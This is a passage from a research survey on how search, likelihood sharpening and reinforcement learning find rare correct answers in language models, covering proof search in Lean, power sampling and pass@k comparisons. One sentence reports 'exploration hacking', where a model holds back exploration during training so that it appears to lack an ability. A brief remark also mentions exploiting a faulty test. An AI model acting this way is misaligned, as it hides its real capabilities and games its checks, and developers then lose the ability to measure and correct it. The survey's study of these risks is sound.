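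The evidence that notes outperform training is weaker than their wins on every task suggest. Liu and colleagues copied the training scores from the original papers, and their own ThetaEvolve runs used one random seed per task. The margins are often tiny, and the circle-packing results show that repeated runs of evolutionary search can differ by more. The saving in computation is much larger and more convincing, and would make notes attractive even if the scores were equal.

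Training is also impractical when each evaluation is slow. Yan and colleagues point out that these systems often generate 512 candidates per training step, so one step can use more resources than a whole run of an efficient evolutionary search. Their system trains only an adviser model, which chooses what to try, while a stronger model writes the code.

### Where the gains run out

Progress usually slows as the search continues. Yan and colleagues describe roughly logarithmic gains, where each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same amount. Late in a search, most candidates are small variants of an already strong program, and their scores can differ by as little as the evaluator's random error, in which case selection depends partly on luck.

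Pourcel and colleagues likewise write that returns to search are typically logarithmic and that the base model's ability sets the limit. In their tests on the ARC-AGI puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. Larger models levelled off higher, at around 25%, but going from 32 billion to 123 billion parameters added only one point. After training on earlier search attempts, the smallest model solved 36% with the same number of attempts, so the puzzles themselves hadn't set the earlier limit.

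Rare solutions may still exist despite the plateau, since 5,200 attempts would usually miss a solution with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing on each attempt. Selection also accounts for part of the shortfall. The system chose its answers by a weighted vote. In tests on a separate set of training puzzles, the vote failed to select a correct answer that the search had found in 9.5% of puzzles, averaged across models.

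The model that proposes changes can also narrow the search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a recurring observation that changes written by language models push programs towards particular structures. In one earlier system, populations with different starting points all converged on similar general-purpose strategies. Selection alone could cause this, since it removes everything but the winners, so the paper studies the proposed changes with selection switched off. If the proposals still converge, more rounds will tend to produce similar programs, much as a revision loop does when it is caught in an attractor. Splitting the population into islands helps only if the model proposes different changes on each one.

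### Proof search

Lean can check unfinished proofs. After each step, it confirms that the step is legal and lists the remaining goals. This checks correctness exactly but doesn't measure progress, because a legal step can leave a goal that is harder than the original or even false. A proved lemma stays proved, but the final proof may not need it.

*VERITAS* (2026) applies such a search to theorems that a language model couldn't prove in one call. It first tries standard proof commands and simple repairs, which need no language model, and only then has a model write new steps. Each additional proof cost two to three cents, compared with seven to eight for two other methods that use Lean's feedback. With GPT-6 Luna, 12 of the 20 proofs found in the first round of model-written steps continued from a partly finished proof, so saving partial work helped.

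A program can also let the model decide how to divide up the proof. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) give a model one Lean file, search tools and immediate error messages. When Lean rejects a submission, another model call summarises what worked and what failed, and the model continues from the same file. On PutnamBench, with the same DeepSeek model, this loop proved 598 of 672 problems at about $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which plans a network of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them, proved 597 at about $1.47 each, using the best of four attempts.

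Conversation length matters too. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 when the program summarised and cleared the conversation after every turn, 72 when it did so after ten turns, and 60 when it did so after 200. Frequent clearing discards what the model has just learned, and very long conversations seem to make it less effective.

Longer attempts can also beat repeated ones on open problems. Moalla and colleagues compared their loop with AlphaProof Nexus, which resolved nine Erdős problems in the study described in the first section. The comparison used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five of those problems.

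| Method | Success rate | Mean cost when successful |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt with h1 | 82.5% | $121 |
| Three attempts with the basic AlphaProof Nexus agent | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |

Including the money spent on failures, one long h1 attempt cost $138 on average, while three shorter attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single attempt. On a sixth problem, the full AlphaProof Nexus did better than both simpler agents, and all 16 h1 attempts ended in Lean timeouts.

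These success rates don't apply to open problems in general, because the comparison used only problems that every method had solved at least once. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets listed as open, it settled eight, or 3.4%. It also disproved a faulty statement of the Poincaré conjecture that left out an assumption. An exact verifier can't catch this kind of error because it checks only the statement it receives.

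The first run of *Eureka* (2026) proved 83.4% of the entries in its benchmarks, and restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2%. On two dozen olympiad problems, the number proved rose from 5 to 22. The restarts also used more compute, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the saved work.

### What the mathematical results cost

The documented budgets behind the mathematical results of 2026 range from cents per theorem to thousands of agents working for days. Bhan and colleagues spent a total of roughly $800 to $1,500 on 51 grid sizes. Moalla and colleagues' accepted proof attempts took up to 95 hours of active work, 1,123 summaries and 7,124 lines of proof, though these maximums may come from different attempts. They also report that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that the agents exchanged millions of messages.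 That is 880,000 agent-hours if every agent ran throughout, but this figure can't be used to estimate p because it doesn't translate into a number of independent attempts.

Moalla and colleagues list the cost as not reported for AxiomProver, which solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and for MerLean, which solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

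Published costs are also hard to compare because reports differ in how they count failed attempts. With Claude Opus 4.7, h1 solved 11 of the same 12 Putnam problems in one attempt each and needed up to six attempts at the last one. This cost $29 per problem, counting only the successful attempts. Giving every problem four attempts also solved all 12, at $106 per problem.

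## Likelihood sharpening, reinforcement learning and what the base model already contains

Lean and test suites give a search information that the model lacks. Many tasks have no such check, so the search has to judge answers using the model alone. One way is to favour the answers with the highest probability under the model. This is a form of *sharpening*, which moves probability towards answers that the model already rates as likely or good, without adding new ones. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines sharpening through a "self-reward", a score computed from the model with no outside feedback.

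Sharpening can use information in the model that ordinary sampling leaves unused, but it can't add any. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but no known method efficiently finds the most probable answer in every case. *Greedy decoding*, which takes the most likely token at each step, often misses it. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most probable answer only when it has more than half of the total probability.

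They also tested best-of-50, scoring each answer by its total log-probability. Compared with greedy decoding, this raised accuracy in 24 of 42 model-task combinations and lowered it in 18. The relative change in accuracy ranged from −15% to +127%. For one model on the MATH problems, correct answers clearly had higher probabilities than wrong ones. Length may explain part of this, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability and long answers often contain more mistakes.

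### The power distribution

A gentler form of sharpening still samples at random but gives likely answers extra weight. If p(y) is the prior probability of a complete answer y, the *power distribution* gives it the probability

p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

where the sum runs over all complete answers y′. With α = 1 this is the prior, and as α grows it concentrates on the most probable answer. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

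Sampling at a low temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time. An example adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows the difference. A model can write only three answers, each two tokens long: ab with probability 0.4, ba with 0.3 and bb with 0.3.

| Answer | Prior | Low temperature (1/4) | Power distribution (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
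| ab | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| ba | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| bb | 30% | 42% | 19% |

The first token is b with probability 0.6, so a low temperature makes b even more likely and ab, the most likely answer, less likely. The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, so ab gains. In a long solution, the first token might be a choice of method. A low temperature favours methods the model often starts with, while the power distribution favours those that lead to at least one very probable solution.

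### Sampling from it

Nobody can add up p(y′)^α over all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers. It repeatedly revises a single answer:

1. Pick a random position in the text and delete everything after it.
2. Have the model write a new ending.
3. Replace the old version with the new one with probability min(1, (p(new)/p(old))^α × q(old)/q(new)), where q is the probability of writing that ending from the cut.

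If the model writes new endings at its ordinary temperature, the expression simplifies to (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1). With α = 4, a version half as probable as the old one then replaces it one time in eight. Occasionally accepting a less probable version lets the chain leave a mediocre answer. After enough steps, its current answer is a sample from the power distribution, but long texts can require an enormous number of steps. Karan and Du therefore build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and make ten revisions after each block. For an average answer of 679 tokens, this generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

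The table gives some of their results with α = 4. The last column is for models trained by reinforcement learning only on MATH problems.

| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
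| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

These results are impressive for a method with no training and no checker, but lowering the temperature alone, which takes no extra compute, gives 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. The large lead over the reinforcement-learning model in the last row is also weak evidence for power sampling, because training on mathematics had made that model worse at programming.

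Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, reproduced the gain over a low temperature on MATH500. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du's sampler scored 73.1%, against 68.3% for a low temperature. If the method is settled at the 30th token of a 3,000-token solution, a random cut falls that early only 1% of the time, so most revisions only reword details. Zhou and colleagues improved the sampler by cutting more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. On MATH500, new endings written from these points gave more varied final answers, and the improved sampler scored 79.0%.

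Speed is a bigger obstacle, since each revision has to wait for the one before. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) targets the same distribution with sequential Monte Carlo, which works on 64 partial answers in parallel. On MATH500, this took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 16 to 28 times for the original sampler. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Power-SMC scored 76.1%, while picking the most probable of 64 complete answers scored 71.4%.

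### The test on AIME problems

Results are less favourable on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler on AIME competition problems with answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

| Model and problems | Greedy decoding | Sampling at temperature 0.6 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
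| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% |

At best, power sampling matched greedy decoding, which needs only one pass. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is very probable under a language model because each repeat makes the next one easier to predict, so a sampler that favours probable text can get stuck repeating itself.

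Zhou and colleagues had reported better results on the 2026 AIME problems, where Qwen3-8B-Base scored 6.4% at a low temperature, 9.5% with Karan and Du's sampler and 10.3% with the improved one. They didn't include greedy decoding, the baseline that power sampling failed to beat in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a single run's score by 3.3 points. The two studies also used different length limits, and it's unclear how close the samplers in either study came to the power distribution. It seems that nobody has yet shown a dependable gain over greedy decoding on problems this hard.

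Sharpening can lower the scores of a model already trained in long reasoning. In Azizi and colleagues' tests on HumanEval, Qwen3-4B, one such model, scored 46.8% with ordinary sampling, 40.8% at a low temperature and 45.7% with Karan and Du's sampler. Azizi and colleagues suspect that strong sharpening from the first token makes such a model end its reasoning too early. Their own method, which sharpens gradually over the first 100 tokens, scored 50.6%.

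### When a rare answer gains

The power distribution can make a rare answer common, but only if the wrong answers are individually rarer. Suppose a correct proof exists in a single wording with a probability of 1/10,000, and the remaining probability is spread over about a million wrong proofs with a probability of one in a million each. With α = 4, the correct proof's share rises to 99%. Small changes to these numbers remove the benefit:

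| Change to the example | Chance of the correct proof with α = 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The correct proof has 100 wordings, each with a probability of 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| One wrong proof has a probability of 1/1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| One wrong proof has a probability of 1/100 | about 1 in 100 million |

The correct proof has the same total probability in every row, but the effect of sharpening depends on how likely each complete text is compared with its rivals. A single high-probability mistake can leave the correct answer with almost no probability, and the same would apply to a rare exploit of a faulty test. Sharpening therefore helps with rare behaviour only where correct answers are also the likeliest complete texts, which is usually not the case on a problem that a model solves once in 10,000 tries.

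The results on MATH-500 fit this. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling raised accuracy on a single try from 71.1% to 73.5%. But over eight tries, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and it missed ten that ordinary sampling solved. The method mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

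### Does reinforcement learning do more?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also changes which answers a model is likely to give. The model attempts many problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This may only perform the search in advance, raising the probability of answers that repeated sampling would have found anyway.

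Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one try at each, but the base models (the versions before training) caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

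Both results can be true. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves the first with probability 1/10 and the second with probability 1/100. Training raises the first probability to 9/10 and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single try (pass@1) rises from 5.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern during one training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

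They also tested whether the trained models' solutions were unlikely under the base model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Under its base model, a trained model's answers had perplexities in the same range as the base model's own more predictable answers. The pass@k curves are better evidence, because this test covered only two AIME problems and a typical perplexity doesn't show that the base model would ever write a given solution.

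Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training but right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. But its average success rate on these problems was already 23.5% per try, and four tries solved 60% of them. Greedy decoding had missed solutions that the base model produced quite often when sampled, so the result doesn't show that the model contains solutions to problems where success is truly rare.

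Some of the improvement from training comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Du and colleagues found that short training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model of about the same size, mainly taught it to put its final answer in the required format. The share of answers in that format rose from 9% to 53%, and the share that were both correct and in that format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Adding a few directions to the untrained model's hidden states had almost the same effect as the short training. A low success rate can therefore mean that a model rarely formats its answer correctly, which is much easier to fix than an inability to find the solution. After 2,000 further steps of training, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

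### A few decisions

Zhang and colleagues found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from a small share of the tokens. They sampled answers from Qwen3-4B-Base, but wherever a version trained by reinforcement learning disagreed with it about the most likely next token, they used the trained model's choice. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, and accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training.

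The first word alone had a surprisingly large effect. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The trained model's later token choices added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same positions instead added only 1.5 points, so sampling less randomly there wasn't enough to match that gain.

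Simple rules couldn't replace those choices. Inserting "Wait" whenever the base model wrote a section header after a formula lowered accuracy to 4.5%. "Wait" had helped in the self-correction experiments because it always followed a planted error, but here the rule often interrupted reasoning that was going well. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and only a few percent were pause words such as "Wait".

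Changing a few decisions can make a rare answer much more common. In the four-step proof from the first section, if training raised the chance of each correct step from 1/10 to 1/2, the whole proof would succeed once in 16 tries instead of once in 10,000.

The mixed method also kept more of the base model's variety. The table shows pass@k on the AIME problems.

| Tries per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Base model with borrowed tokens |
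|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns reproduce Yue and colleagues' finding, with the base model catching up only at 256 tries. The third suggests that the choices learned in training remain useful at large k, and that the trained model loses ground because it has become less varied. The mixed method's lead of six points over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. The comparison counts attempts without adjusting for the extra compute the mixed method needs to run both models for every token.

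### Ability or lucky guesses

A high pass@256 can overstate what a model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 tries, and about a 64% chance in 1,024. Language models guess less evenly and repeat many of their mistakes, so they are less likely to get the right answer by luck.

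Base models may still gain more from lucky guesses, because their more varied mistakes cover more of the possible numbers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 answers from the base model contained 9.4 different final answers on average, compared with 8.0 after training. The base model's score rose by nine points between 128 and 256 tries, but random guessing on the problems it hadn't yet solved would have produced a rise of nearly six.

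Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, leaving out an unclear case, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. So at least some rare successes come from sound reasoning, although six AIME problems are too few to estimate how many are lucky.

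Base models also caught up with trained ones on programming tasks. This is stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. A weak test suite can still accept wrong programs, but these errors could produce the crossover only if they differed systematically between base and trained models.

A crossover at large k also matters mainly to users who have a reliable checker and can run hundreds of tries. They might do better with the base model. Users without a checker need a correct answer in the first few tries, where the trained models were far ahead.

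### Training without a single success

Reinforcement learning has its own difficulty with rare behaviour, which is easiest to see in GRPO, the method behind most of these trained models. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward r_i of 1 or 0. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its *advantage*:

(r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

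In a group of eight with one success, the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so training strongly reinforces the success. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem's rewards. When a proof has a probability of 1/10,000 per attempt, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success.

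When a model doesn't succeed at a task, a developer can't assume that it lacks the ability. The model might instead have held back exploration during training, which Jang and colleagues (2026) discuss as *exploration hacking*.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, deal with the missing signal by training the model on teacher-written solutions before reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they sample every training problem up to 256 times to find those the model solves rarely or never. They then train it on solutions to ten problems it solves only after many tries and ten it doesn't solve at all. Next, they apply ordinary reinforcement learning to problems chosen so that enough groups contain a success.

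The full method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models and three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the method's extra steps, lowered it by 0.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024, pass@256 was 46.7% at the start, 50.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 60.0% after the full method.

This is good evidence that training can help a model solve problems in 256 tries that it previously couldn't, but not all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions contain information that the model may not have had. Yue and colleagues had already found that *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, raises pass@k at both small and large k.

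The average for ordinary reinforcement learning also hides large differences between models. From Cai and colleagues' figures, pass@256 averaged over the three benchmarks rose by 14 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by 15 for a Llama model. The Qwen gain, which involved no teacher, is an exception to the pattern Yue and colleagues described. However, some starting scores are oddly low. A DeepSeek model already trained to reason solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 tries, perhaps because the length limit cut off many of its answers or the grader failed to read them. If so, part of the gains could come from shorter or better-formatted answers, as in Du and colleagues' experiments. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models solved new problems after longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning, so the dispute is not settled.

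### What the base model contributes to exploration

Better exploration during training could find rare successes sooner, but there is a theoretical limit to how much work it can save. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) separately count the answers a checker has to mark and the answers the training algorithm has to draw. They study a simplified family of models in which training adjusts the weights on a fixed list of features.

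Standard methods mark every answer they draw, so they may need about as many marks as the coverage coefficient C, which is 10,000 for a one-in-10,000 proof. Methods that deliberately seek out informative answers can manage with far fewer, even if the base model almost never writes a good answer. The number of draws can't shrink in the same way. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least roughly

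min(C, e^(R/β))

draws, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. Here C compares the base model with the best policy under that penalty. A strong penalty keeps that policy close to the base model, which makes the task easier but rules out most rare answers. With a weak penalty the second term is enormous, and C sets the cost. The bound holds even if the algorithm can draw from partly trained models along the way.

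Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs few marks and a number of draws that grows only polynomially with C. This would help when marking takes a lot of work, for example when experts have to read the proofs. They avoid this dependence on C only under further assumptions, by exploring one step at a time. The number of draws then depends on how well the base model covers each next step, which can be far better than its coverage of whole answers, as in the four-step proof.
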